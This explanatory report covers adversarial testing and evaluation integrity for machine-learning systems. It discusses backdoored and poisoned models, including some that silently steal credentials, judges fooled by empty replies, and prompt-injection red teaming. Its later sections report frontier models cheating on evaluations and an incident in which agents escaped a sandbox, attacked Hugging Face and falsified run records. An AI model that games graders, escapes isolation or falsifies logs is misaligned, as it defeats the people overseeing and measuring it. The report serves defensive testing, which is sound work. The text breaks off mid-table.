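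A scan can miss a poisoned model. The audit method in *Localize-and-Detect* reported one successfully poisoned model as clean, in a test that covered only one model family.

Pruning or fine-tuning a model may weaken a backdoor, but a team that doesn't know the trigger can't measure how much of the backdoor remains. The repaired model will do well on ordinary data, just as it did before. Retraining without the suspect data is more reliable, and good provenance records help the team identify which data to remove.

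### Models from outside suppliers

The sign company started from a pre-trained model in a public repository. It can't filter or split that model's training data because it has never seen the data. Most companies that adapt a language model are in the same position.

Smith and Ingram recommend checking a model's hash or digital signature, using reputable sources, scanning for malicious code and testing the model in isolation. They also advise turning on the safe loading options that many AI libraries offer, although these can fail. Keras, a widely used library, has a safe mode that blocks hidden code, but even an up-to-date copy of Keras may still run old, vulnerable code when it loads a model file from an earlier version.

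These checks protect the company from someone who tampers with the file on its way from the publisher. They don't help if the publisher is the attacker, as in the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues. The backdoored models in those experiments stole credentials on at least 99.6% of requests containing the trigger and didn't mention the theft in their replies to the user. Across 18 benchmarks, the larger poisoned models scored about the same on average as the original. The smaller ones lost around 6 points, which a buyer could easily mistake for a normal side effect of fine-tuning. Good benchmark scores and months of reliable service would not have exposed the backdoor in models of either size.

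Adapters are small and easy to swap, but they deserve the same suspicion as complete models. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes a poisoned adapter that stays mostly inactive until the user compresses the model to save memory. After compression, the attack succeeded 37% of the time in one setting and 48% in another when 1% of the adapter's training examples were poisoned. Before compression, it succeeded at most 9% of the time, even with 20% poisoned.

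A buyer can ask the supplier for provenance records and make them a contract requirement, but often cannot check them. The sign company's surest option is to train from scratch on its own photographs, which takes longer and will probably lower accuracy. It could also build a second recogniser on a model from an unrelated publisher, which is unlikely to have planted the same trigger, and have the car slow down when the two recognisers disagree. This would double the computation in the car, and both recognisers would still learn from the same 40,000 public photographs.

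## How attacks undermine the validation process

A test result predicts how a system will do in use only under certain conditions. The test inputs have to resemble the inputs the system will meet, the expected answers have to be right, and the scoring has to work. Suppose the sign company tests its recogniser on 10,000 photographs picked at random from ordinary driving, and the recogniser reads 98% of them correctly. The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

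1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02 / 10,000) ≈ 0.003

so the company can expect between 97.7% and 98.3% on similar roads. But this calculation assumes that chance picks the photographs. An attacker picks inputs on purpose, and may also have reached the labels or the scoring program. The margin of error covers none of this, however many photographs the company uses.

### Test data from a poisoned source

The easiest way to get validation or test data is to set aside part of the training collection at random. If an attacker has planted 200 of the sign company's 100,000 photographs, and the company sets aside 10,000, about 20 of those 10,000 will be the attacker's.

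Suppose 20 of a company's 10,000 test photographs show stop signs with a small yellow mark, and an attacker has labelled them as speed-limit signs. The company compares two models that each read 98% of the other 9,980 photographs correctly. The clean model recognises the marked signs as stop signs, which the test counts as errors, so it scores 97.8%. The backdoored model reads them as speed-limit signs and scores 98.0%, so it ranks slightly higher than the clean model.

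Cruder poisoning is easier to notice if the test labels are correct. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) trained simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 2,000 unaltered ones. When they mislabelled 20% of the training images, the accuracy of logistic regression, a common method, fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. If the test labels had come from the same corrupted collection, even a perfect classifier would have scored only about 80%. The team would have known that something was wrong, but not whether the fault lay in the model or the labels. They might also have blamed accidental mislabelling, which can affect up to 30% of the labels in a dataset, according to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020).

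### A trigger that no test input contains

Test data from a clean source can also fail to reveal a backdoor. Suppose a backdoored model is right on 98% of clean inputs and wrong on every input with the trigger. If none of the 10,000 test inputs contains the trigger, the model scores 98%, the same as a harmless model that is equally accurate on clean inputs.

A few triggered inputs in the test set would not change the model's overall accuracy much. If 100 of 10,000 test photographs contain the trigger and the model gets all of them wrong, but gets 98% of the other 9,900 right, it scores 97.0%. A drop of one point looks like an ordinary difference between two training runs. To see the backdoor, the company would have to score the triggered photographs separately, which it can't do without knowing the trigger, or at least suspecting it.

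A larger test set doesn't reliably expose a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger appears by accident in one photograph in a million, a random set of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing it.

Khan and Abusager measured this with a BadNets-type backdoor, placing a 3-by-3-pixel white square on 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. The attack succeeded on 96.67% to 100% of test images with the square. On the handwritten digits, accuracy on clean images never fell by more than 1.15 points, and one backdoored model, a random forest, got one more clean image right than its unpoisoned version. The same type of model had lost less than a point when a fifth of its training labels were wrong, so resistance to one form of poisoning is no evidence of resistance to another. The study is small and uses simple classifiers and far more poison than a real attacker would probably manage, but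 the language model experiments in the previous section showed the same pattern with much less poison.

Monitoring validation accuracy during training doesn't reveal poisoning. *MetaPoison* (2020) trained 72 models on CIFAR-10 at each of three levels of poisoning. Validation accuracy levelled off at about 80% in every case, and the curves didn't show which models had learned from poisoned data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* points out that an attacker who trains a model for a customer has to keep accuracy high so that the model passes the customer's validation. The attacker can presumably check this before handing the model over.

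Validation of medical language models can also miss attacks that don't use secret triggers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from such results that benchmark performance can't be the main sign that a medical model is safe.

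### Validation data that steer the choice of model

An attacker who can edit the validation data can influence the choice of model without changing the training set. Suppose the sign company is choosing between two models: A reads 9,600 of 10,000 validation photographs correctly, and B reads 9,560. The attacker wants the company to pick B, perhaps because a planted backdoor works only with B's settings. The attacker finds photographs that A reads correctly and B misreads, and changes their labels to B's answer. Each change lowers A's score by one and raises B's by one. After 21 changes, B leads by 9,581 to 9,579.

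The attacker has altered 0.21% of the labels, which a spot check would probably miss. The example assumes the attacker can see both candidates' answers, as an employee or an intruder in the company's systems might. An outsider would have to alter more labels or get lucky.

The closest experiments concern a related problem, in which the attacker poisons the training data to make the model's loss on the defender's validation set as high as possible. The attacker in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) also expects the defender to respond by changing the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that stops a model from following individual examples too closely. Earlier work had left this response out.

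A trusted validation set can still help an attacker who poisons the training data. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) reports that a larger validation set made the attack more damaging when the model had no regularisation. The attacker had more examples to work with, so the poison also did more harm on new data. With regularisation, the best validation set size depended on the task. These attacks assume a very well-informed attacker, which is a good reason to keep the validation data secret as well as correct.

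Even when the validation data is sound, a team that doesn't know about a backdoor can end up choosing the more dangerous model because it has higher validation accuracy. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) measured how often a backdoor worked at different points in the training of a model with 3 billion parameters. The success rate rose from 21.4% after two passes through the data to 92.8% after ten, when validation accuracy was also 4.5% higher.

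### Leaked test questions

If test questions and their answers leak into the training data, the model can repeat memorised answers. Suppose a model can really answer 60% of a certain kind of question, and 100 of the 500 questions in a test have leaked. The model gets all 100 leaked questions right and 240 of the other 400, so it scores 68%.

Training and test data can overlap by accident. The sign company might film a street and put one frame in the training set and the next, almost identical frame in the test set. Its pre-trained model may have learned from the same public photographs that the company later uses for testing. But a supplier can also deliberately train on a published test to win a contract, and the buyer would see the same inflated score.

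Leaks of test data are especially misleading in security tests. If a developer trained a chatbot to refuse all 200 prompts in a public collection of jailbreaks, the attack success rate on that collection would be zero, but this would be little evidence that the chatbot could resist other jailbreaks. Testers can check by using new prompts of similar difficulty. A much higher attack success rate on the new prompts suggests that the chatbot memorised the old ones.

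A system with internet access may not need to memorise the answers, because it can look for them during the test. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that the vast majority of cheating by its models in training involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history.

### Deceiving an automated grader

A short program can easily mark a sign recogniser's answers by comparing labels. Free text is harder to mark, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. An attacker who can't answer the questions can then try to write something the judge will accept. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys these attacks, including tampering with a judge's training and deceiving one that is already trained.

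The deception can be very simple. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Solution", which the judge marked as correct. The researchers then gave various judges a question, the correct answer and one of ten replies with no content, such as a blank space or a colon. The table shows the share of these empty replies that the judges marked as correct on one set of general questions.

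| Judge | Average over ten replies | Most effective reply |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Claude-4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Retrained judge (7 billion parameters) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, a system that answered every question with "Thought process:" would have scored 28.9% without solving anything. The two strongest commercial judges were fooled much less often, though on a second dataset GPT-o1 accepted 10.8% of the same empty replies. All these judges are now old models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The test needs so few resources that any team can repeat it on its own judge.

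Zhao and colleagues retrained their judges on 160,000 ordinary examples and 20,000 contentless openings marked as wrong. The smaller judge still agreed closely with human markers. The researchers describe the remaining error rates as near zero, although the larger judge accepted some empty replies about 5% of the time on the second dataset. A majority vote over several judgments was not a reliable defence. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, so that the judge compared only the reply and the reference answer, helped substantially.

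*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a long training run on mathematics problems in which the model produced empty replies from step 169 onward and a weak judge gave them full marks. Training the judge to resist such tricks cut the average number of wrong answers it passed from 655 to 42 over ten runs. The wrong answers it still passed were coherent mathematics containing a mistake, which a human checker would also find harder to spot than an empty reply.

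Commercial products have the same weakness. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that Alibaba's judging platform was vulnerable and that robustness varied a lot with the wording of the judge's instructions. A team that changes this wording therefore has to test the judge again.

### When the system under test interferes

In the cases so far, a person outside the test planted something or wrote a deceptive answer. Recent language models that operate software tools can also disrupt their own evaluation without an outside attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls an action cheating if it breaks a task's rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. The term doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

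AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for hacking skills tried to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The institute used a language model to search the records of each run for cheating, and treats its figures as lower limits because it may miss cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often.

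Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was unreliable, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning beforehand. AISI reviews the records of its published evaluations by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its results. This doesn't rule out cheating that the reviewers missed.

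Cheating by a model during an evaluation can greatly change the result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

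| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of the three measurements as robust, and no way of treating the cheating attempts is obviously right. A model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly if cheating had been impossible, so counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability. Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so the evaluation's own result contributed little to that conclusion.

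### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit a known software weakness. The agents were supposed to work separately in a closed environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the public model repository. Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into parts of its production systems.

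OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. OpenAI's own report puts more weight on a search for solutions online. The researchers' explanation fits the order of events better, since the agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers before the attack but still lacked a way to make them look honestly earned.

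The agents expected the scorer to read the record of each run and reject any answer obtained improperly. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not built that check into the scorer, so it would have accepted such answers. Only this mistaken expectation kept the agents from submitting them.

The two reports also describe attempts to falsify the records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but it may have missed others. The outside investigation was also limited because the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

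Faulty test questions contributed to the trouble, so removing impossible tasks makes a test safer as well as fairer. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. In a similar case at AISI, an agent given an accidentally impossible task tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems from outside.

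### Protecting the evaluation data

The sign company's best protection against a poisoned source is a test set from a different source. It can photograph 10,000 signs itself and have its own staff label them. An attacker who takes over a public website can't alter these photographs. But the company pays for each one, and rare signs in rare weather will be missing. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a proposal for the US Department of Defense, that testers often need more data than they can feasibly collect. A clean test set also contains no triggers, so the company still has to add its own attacked images.

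Access control keeps the test set out of the training data and away from people who might edit it. The engineers who train the model should receive only a score, not the test images. They should also get only a few attempts, because even a score reveals something about the test set. If they submit 100 models with unrelated errors, each with a true accuracy of 98%, the best will score about 98.35% by chance, and reporting that score would overstate the model's accuracy.

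The company can hash its test data as it does its training photographs. The hashes would have exposed the 21 altered labels if the company had hashed the label file as well as the pictures. The company also needs to hash the scoring program and store the list of hashes where nobody who can edit the data can also edit the list. As with training data, hashes miss labels that were wrong from the start and leaks of near-identical pictures.

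### Protecting the grader

A grader should run on a separate computer from the system under test. The system should be able to submit an answer but not read the expected answers, the scoring program or other systems' records. Each run's records should go straight to storage that the system can't reach. OpenAI had meant its test environment to be isolated, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a supporting service. OpenAI's report recommends several independent controls for each purpose, because any one of them may fail.

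Isolation doesn't protect a language model that acts as a judge, because the judge has to read the answer, and the answer can contain an attack. A simple program should mark the answers where possible. If the task needs a judge, the team can mix empty and deliberately wrong answers in with the real ones and count how many the judge passes.

People can check a random sample of the marks. If a share p of the accepted answers is really wrong, a sample of n answers contains at least one of them with probability

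1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of answers are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one wrong answer, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The checker must also recognise the mistake, which is doubtful for long mathematical arguments or falsified records. Sampling can't reveal a backdoor if no test input contains the trigger, even if the checker marks every answer correctly.

A second evaluator helps most when it tends to make different mistakes from the first. If two evaluators each pass 10% of bad answers and their errors are unrelated, both will pass only 1%. If the same empty phrase fools both, the second adds almost nothing. Alber and colleagues instead checked medical answers against a database of established medical relationships. This caught about 92% of the harmful answers, but nearly a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless.

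The second evaluator can also be another organisation, but then its independence matters. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Dividing the work between evaluators can also leave gaps. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes two reviews. The security testers look for familiar software flaws but don't try altered inputs. The safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable but doesn't consider that a deceptive image could make the robot move dangerously. The robot is still open to attack, even though each review may be correct within its scope.

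## Building adversarial tests into the testing pipeline

A test can be too easy even with sound test data and a protected grader. Suppose an engineer at the sign company adds stickers to photographs at random, and the recogniser reads 97% of the signs correctly. That figure may be accurate, but an attacker who computes which stickers to add could still fool the recogniser on most signs. The test plan therefore has to specify how much effort the testers will put into finding attacks that work.

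### From threat model to test plan

In the company's threat model, the attacker has full knowledge of the machine learning model and can put any pattern on up to 5% of the sign, which is seen from 5 to 50 metres away by day or night. The test plan sets out how the testers will search for attacks within those limits. The figures are invented.

| Item | Plan for the sticker test |
|---|---|
| System | Model version 4.2 after compression, with the camera's own image processing |
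| Test images | 1,000 signs that the company photographed and labelled itself |
| Attacker's knowledge | The weights, the training method and every defence |
| Search | 20 sticker positions per sign, 5 random starts for each, 100 steps per start |
| Attacker's goals | Any wrong reading; in a separate search, a higher speed limit |
| Physical check | The 50 most effective stickers, printed and photographed on real signs |

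The search takes 10,000 gradient steps per sign, or 10 million in total. A computer that runs 1,000 steps a second needs just under three hours. The testers can check whether this is enough by doubling the number of steps or starts. If robust accuracy keeps falling, the first search stopped too early.

Suppose the recogniser reads 980 of the 1,000 signs correctly without stickers, and the testers find a sticker that fools it on 294 of those 980. Clean accuracy is then 98%, robust accuracy is 68.6% (686 of 1,000), and the attack success rate is 30% (294 of 980). If only 49 of the 294 wrong readings were higher speed limits, a supplier could truthfully report a 5% success rate for that more dangerous goal. That figure would be too low, because the search was for any wrong reading. The testers need the second search, which pushes the model towards higher limits, to measure success at that goal.

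Before the run, the company should write down which results would stop the release, since people easily excuse a bad result once they have seen it. If the model fails, the company can retrain it, restrict where the car uses it or add a protection elsewhere in the car. Then it has to compute new stickers, because the old ones were made to fool the old system.

Backdoors need a different kind of test. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on testing AI for the US Air Force, describes testing a model against every possible trigger as intractable. For backdoors that degrade overall performance, it recommends a monitor that checks the model in use. Testers check the monitor by making the model fail with a simulated backdoor attack and seeing whether the monitor detects the failure. The sign company could test its backdoor scan in the same way,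 by planting a yellow-mark backdoor in a copy of its model. If the scan misses the planted backdoor, a clean result on the real model is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

### How a model can hide its gradients

A weak attack can make an ineffective defence look strong. In a two-class classifier where the correct class's score exceeds the other's by m, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the gradient an attacker follows is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ). When m is 5, this factor is about 0.0067, which is small but usable.

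Suppose the developer multiplies all the scores by 100. The same class wins on every picture, so every adversarial example for the old model still works. But the lead is now 500, and the factor is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the sign of zero, which is also zero, so it never moves the pixels. The attack fails on most pictures, and the measured robust accuracy rises almost to the clean accuracy, although the model is as vulnerable as before.

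This effect is called gradient masking. Defences that necessarily cause it rely on obfuscated gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) divides these into three types, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduces a counter-attack for each.

| Type | Example of a defence | Counter-attack |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | Round every brightness value before classifying | Replace the rounding with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient |
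| Stochastic gradients | Resize each picture by a random amount | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Exploding or vanishing gradients | Pass the picture through a network many times to clean it | Search over a different variable that avoids the long chain of steps |

Rounding shows how misleading the first type can be. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 32. Small changes usually don't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But if an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 steps, about half of all brightness values are close enough to a rounding threshold to cross it, and each pixel that crosses changes by 32 steps in the image the classifier receives. To find these changes, the attacker includes the rounding when computing the model's answer but ignores it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient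 is usually accurate enough to show which pixels to change.

Athalye and his co-authors tried their techniques on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was one of the two that held up, which is a large part of why developers still use it.

The same work gives testers some warning signs. A one-step attack should not beat an attack with many steps, and an attacker who sees only the model's answers should not beat one who has its weights. If either happens, the gradient is probably pointing the stronger attack in the wrong direction. Testers can also remove the perturbation budget. An attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a different sign, so the success rate should reach 100%. If it stops at 60%, the search is broken, and the robust accuracy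 it was used to measure at a small budget can't be trusted.

### Attacks built for one defence

After 2018, researchers who proposed a defence were expected to try adaptive attacks on it, and many did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences whose creators had tried adaptive attacks, and circumvented all of them. Some of their strategies worked on several defences, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need careful tuning to the specific defence.

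A defence's creators are badly placed to do this tuning because they have usually spent months making attacks fail and see a failed attack as success. The sign company can reduce this bias by giving the sticker test to engineers who did not train the model and rewarding them for breaking it.

The pattern has continued since. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to an image, then uses an image generator to clean it before classification. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that the defence's apparent robustness collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly. Earlier evaluations had done neither. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent this collapse.

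### AutoAttack

Few companies can hire a specialist to attack every model they train. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that anybody can run. The test, which RobustBench uses for its rankings, combines four attacks with fixed settings, so a developer can't weaken it by choosing a bad step size.

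Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The first uses the ordinary loss. The second uses a loss that divides one difference between class scores by another, so if a developer multiplies every score by 100, the factor cancels and the gradient doesn't vanish. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the input at random and keeps a change if it brings the model closer to a mistake. It uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't affect it.

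A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 pictures, and 30 of those pictures are the same. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they fool the model on 50 pictures, which lowers the figure to 50%. Croce and Hein found that some attacks failed badly on some models, but at least one in the group always worked well.

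Talluri reports that when more than 50 defended models were retested, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. Most of the original evaluations had been done in good faith with real attacks, but with the wrong settings or the wrong loss function.

AutoAttack still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, as the stronger attack on MeanSparse showed. Talluri cites another attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It was designed for models in which one part of the loss dominates the rest.

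Tramèr and colleagues hold that attacks must be tuned to each defence, while AutoAttack needs no tuning. A testing pipeline can use both, with AutoAttack as the minimum test. For a network whose only defence is adversarial training, AutoAttack is usually close to the best attack available. If a developer adds anything unusual, such as rounding, randomness or a filter, someone has to study that addition and design an attack against it.

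The sign company can't use AutoAttack's result to assess its sticker threat because the standard version makes small changes to the whole picture. The engineers have to rebuild the attacks for a small region with no limit on brightness, but they can still run several dissimilar attacks and count the worst result for each picture.

### What software can run unattended

Talluri's AUTO-ART (2026), open-source software with more than 50 attacks and 28 defence modules, is an attempt to automate more of the pipeline. It first screens a model for masked gradients and estimates its robustness without attacking it. It then runs attacks under several kinds of perturbation budget and compares the average and worst results with thresholds. Its report gives these results and links the findings to security frameworks.

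The quick estimate, called RDI, looks at how the network represents pictures internally. It compares the average distance between classes with the spread inside each class:

RDI = (distance between classes − spread within classes) / distance between classes

If the classes are 10 units apart and the spread is 3, RDI is 0.7. Widely separated, compact classes should be harder to confuse. Talluri tested the software on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. RDI ranked more than nine in ten pairs of models in the same order as AutoAttack did.

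In his tests, robust accuracy was on average 12.3 points lower for the mean over several kinds of budget than for the usual ℓ∞ budget, and 23.5 points lower for the worst kind. The mean and the worst case therefore differed by 11.2 points, although the paper's abstract gives the gap as 23.5. The worst kind was always the ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes and so lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot. A small sticker is closer to this kind of change than to faint noise over the whole picture.

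The screening for masked gradients is less convincing. It caught 92% of twelve configurations known to mask their gradients, but Talluri had chosen the alarm threshold using the same twelve. His published formula also measures the average size of the gradient and raises an alarm when it is large. The model with its scores multiplied by 100 has a gradient of almost zero, so it would pass this check. A comparison between white-box and black-box attacks might catch it, but the software flags a model only when two of its three checks raise an alarm. The timings are also inconsistent. Talluri reports that screening is 30 times faster than AutoAttack, but his figures for the largest network, 15 seconds for screening and 5,420 for AutoAttack, make it more than 300 times faster.

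AUTO-ART is still a reasonable first pass for a team without specialists. Its tests covered only one set of small photographs, so a company should not use its thresholds to decide whether to release a model. The running time of 5,420 seconds, about an hour and a half on one graphics processor, also suggests that a team working with small pictures has time to run AutoAttack itself on every serious candidate.

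Dioptra, a free, open-source platform from NIST, helps testers keep track of what they tested. They can combine models, datasets, attacks, defences and measurements as interchangeable parts, and control the platform through a web page or from their own programs. Dioptra saves a snapshot of the parts and settings behind each experiment, so another person can repeat the experiment later. NIST intends it for developers, auditors and buyers who want to test a model before acquiring it.

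The sign company could store its sticker attack in Dioptra and run it with the same settings on version 4.3. An auditor could then check that the newer version's better score didn't come from a shorter search. Dioptra doesn't choose the threat model or strengthen a weak attack, so a repeatable experiment can still give misleading results.

### Language models and red teams

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models. Gemini can use software tools to act for a user, and some of those tools bring in text written by strangers, which may contain hidden instructions. An attacker who plants these instructions can't change the model or the user's request, so the testers may change only the outside text.

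Google DeepMind uses both manual and automated red teaming, in which people or programs take the attacker's role and try to make the system fail. In the automated version, a program typically writes a hidden instruction, checks whether the model followed it, and uses the result to write a better one. This is similar to the repeated steps of PGD, except that the program rewrites sentences instead of changing pixels.

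The report shows how much the choice of attacks matters. The success rate of a fixed set of attacks fell from 92% to 18%, while adaptive attacks still succeeded 94.6% of the time in one scenario. The two figures can't be compared directly because the second covers only that scenario, but it shows that the 18% doesn't measure the risk from a determined attacker. In a separate statement on Gemini's security, Google DeepMind (2025) recommends measuring robustness with harder, adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, reports that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90% of the time.

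Software can do much of this testing. It can repeat known attacks on each new version, produce thousands of rewordings and check outcomes that leave a clear trace, such as an email sent to the wrong address. Automated attackers are also improving. Talluri cites AutoRedTeamer, a pair of cooperating agents that keep a record of which attacks worked. Its success rate was 20% higher than that of earlier methods, at 46% lower cost.

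People still have to decide what counts as harm, notice attack routes missing from the list, and judge unclear outcomes. For example, if a chatbot summarises a planted document and repeats its false claim with a warning, a program may be unable to determine whether the attack succeeded. People also have to carry out physical tests, such as putting printed stickers on signs outdoors.

It is less clear how long people will be needed to design adaptive attacks. In AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark that Talluri summarises, Carlini and colleagues asked AI agents to break published defences for image classifiers. The agent that did best on simplified exercises broke 75% of those, but only 13% of the defences in their original research code. Another broke 54% and 21%, respectively. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so these rates probably understate what current ones can do.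 The gap between exercises and real code is still a reason to test an automated attacker on defences that people have already broken before relying on it to test a new defence.

The National Academies recommend a close link between red teams and routine testing. When a red team finds a new attack, the testers turn it into an experiment they can repeat on every later version of the system. This frees the red team to look for the next weakness.

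### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a red team makes n independent attempts at prompt injection and none succeeds. If each attempt really succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The team can then state with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n. After 300 failed attempts the limit is 1%, and to get it down to 0.1% the team needs about 3,000.

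A limit of 1% is less comforting than it sounds. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Even if all 300 attack attempts in a test fail, an attacker who can send 100 emails to an assistant may still have a better than even chance of succeeding.

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which they often are not. Suppose the 300 attempts are 10 ideas with 30 wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The team then has evidence from only 10 independent attempts, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. Repeating one prompt on a system that always gives the same answer adds no evidence. Similarly, 30 photographs of one sign from a single drive are closer to one test than to 30.

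An average success rate of 1% can also arise in two different ways. If every prompt works 1% of the time, an attacker can repeat any prompt and will probably succeed within 100 tries. If 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do, repeating a failed prompt never helps, but an attacker who finds one that works can use it on every customer. To distinguish these cases, testers have to run each prompt several times and record each prompt's results separately.

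Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first, which makes the 63% too low. The 3/n limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as those in the test, so it doesn't limit the success rate of kinds of attack that the red team never tried.

Comparing two versions of a model takes more attack attempts than people tend to expect. Suppose 40 of 400 attacks succeed against the old version and 28 of 400 against the new one. The success rate has dropped from 10% to 7%, but the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.9 percentage points, so the 3-point drop could be due to chance.

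### Testing the system's purpose

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. Testers usually prove success by getting access they shouldn't have, for instance to an administrator's account. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that this criterion misses attacks that don't involve unauthorised access. They would count a test as successful if an attacker, under a stated threat model, can feasibly make the AI behave in a way that violates one of the system's operational objectives, which are outcomes the system has to preserve, such as passing every serious security alert to a human analyst.

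One example is an assistant that sorts alerts for a company's security team. An attacker without a login puts instructions on a web page or in a log entry for automated readers to treat related alerts as false alarms. If the assistant follows them and downgrades a serious incident, the attacker has defeated the assistant's purpose without compromising any password or server.

Their procedure has six steps:

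1. Define the operational objectives precisely enough to test.
2. Identify which AI behaviour affects each objective.
3. List the ways an attacker could influence that behaviour.
4. Decide which behaviour will count as a failure.
5. Run attack scenarios, repeating them where the system's answers vary.
6. Report the evidence from the attacker's action to the violated objective.

To test the alert assistant, testers would first run an incident without the planted text to confirm that the assistant handles it correctly. They would then add the text and repeat the run, recording the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, tool permissions and number of successes. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe this test but report no measurements from it. Their proposal so far consists of definitions and a procedure, with no evidence that it finds more problems than existing methods.

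Their case against testing only the model is that a model error has no fixed meaning for security. Later controls may catch a bad answer, or a slightly wrong answer may do serious damage once another program acts on it. An attacker can also cause a failure through the documents a system retrieves or the tools it may use, which a test of the model alone would not include. They separate five possible results, which work well for the sign company:

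| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | A sticker repeatedly makes the car exceed the limit on ordinary roads |
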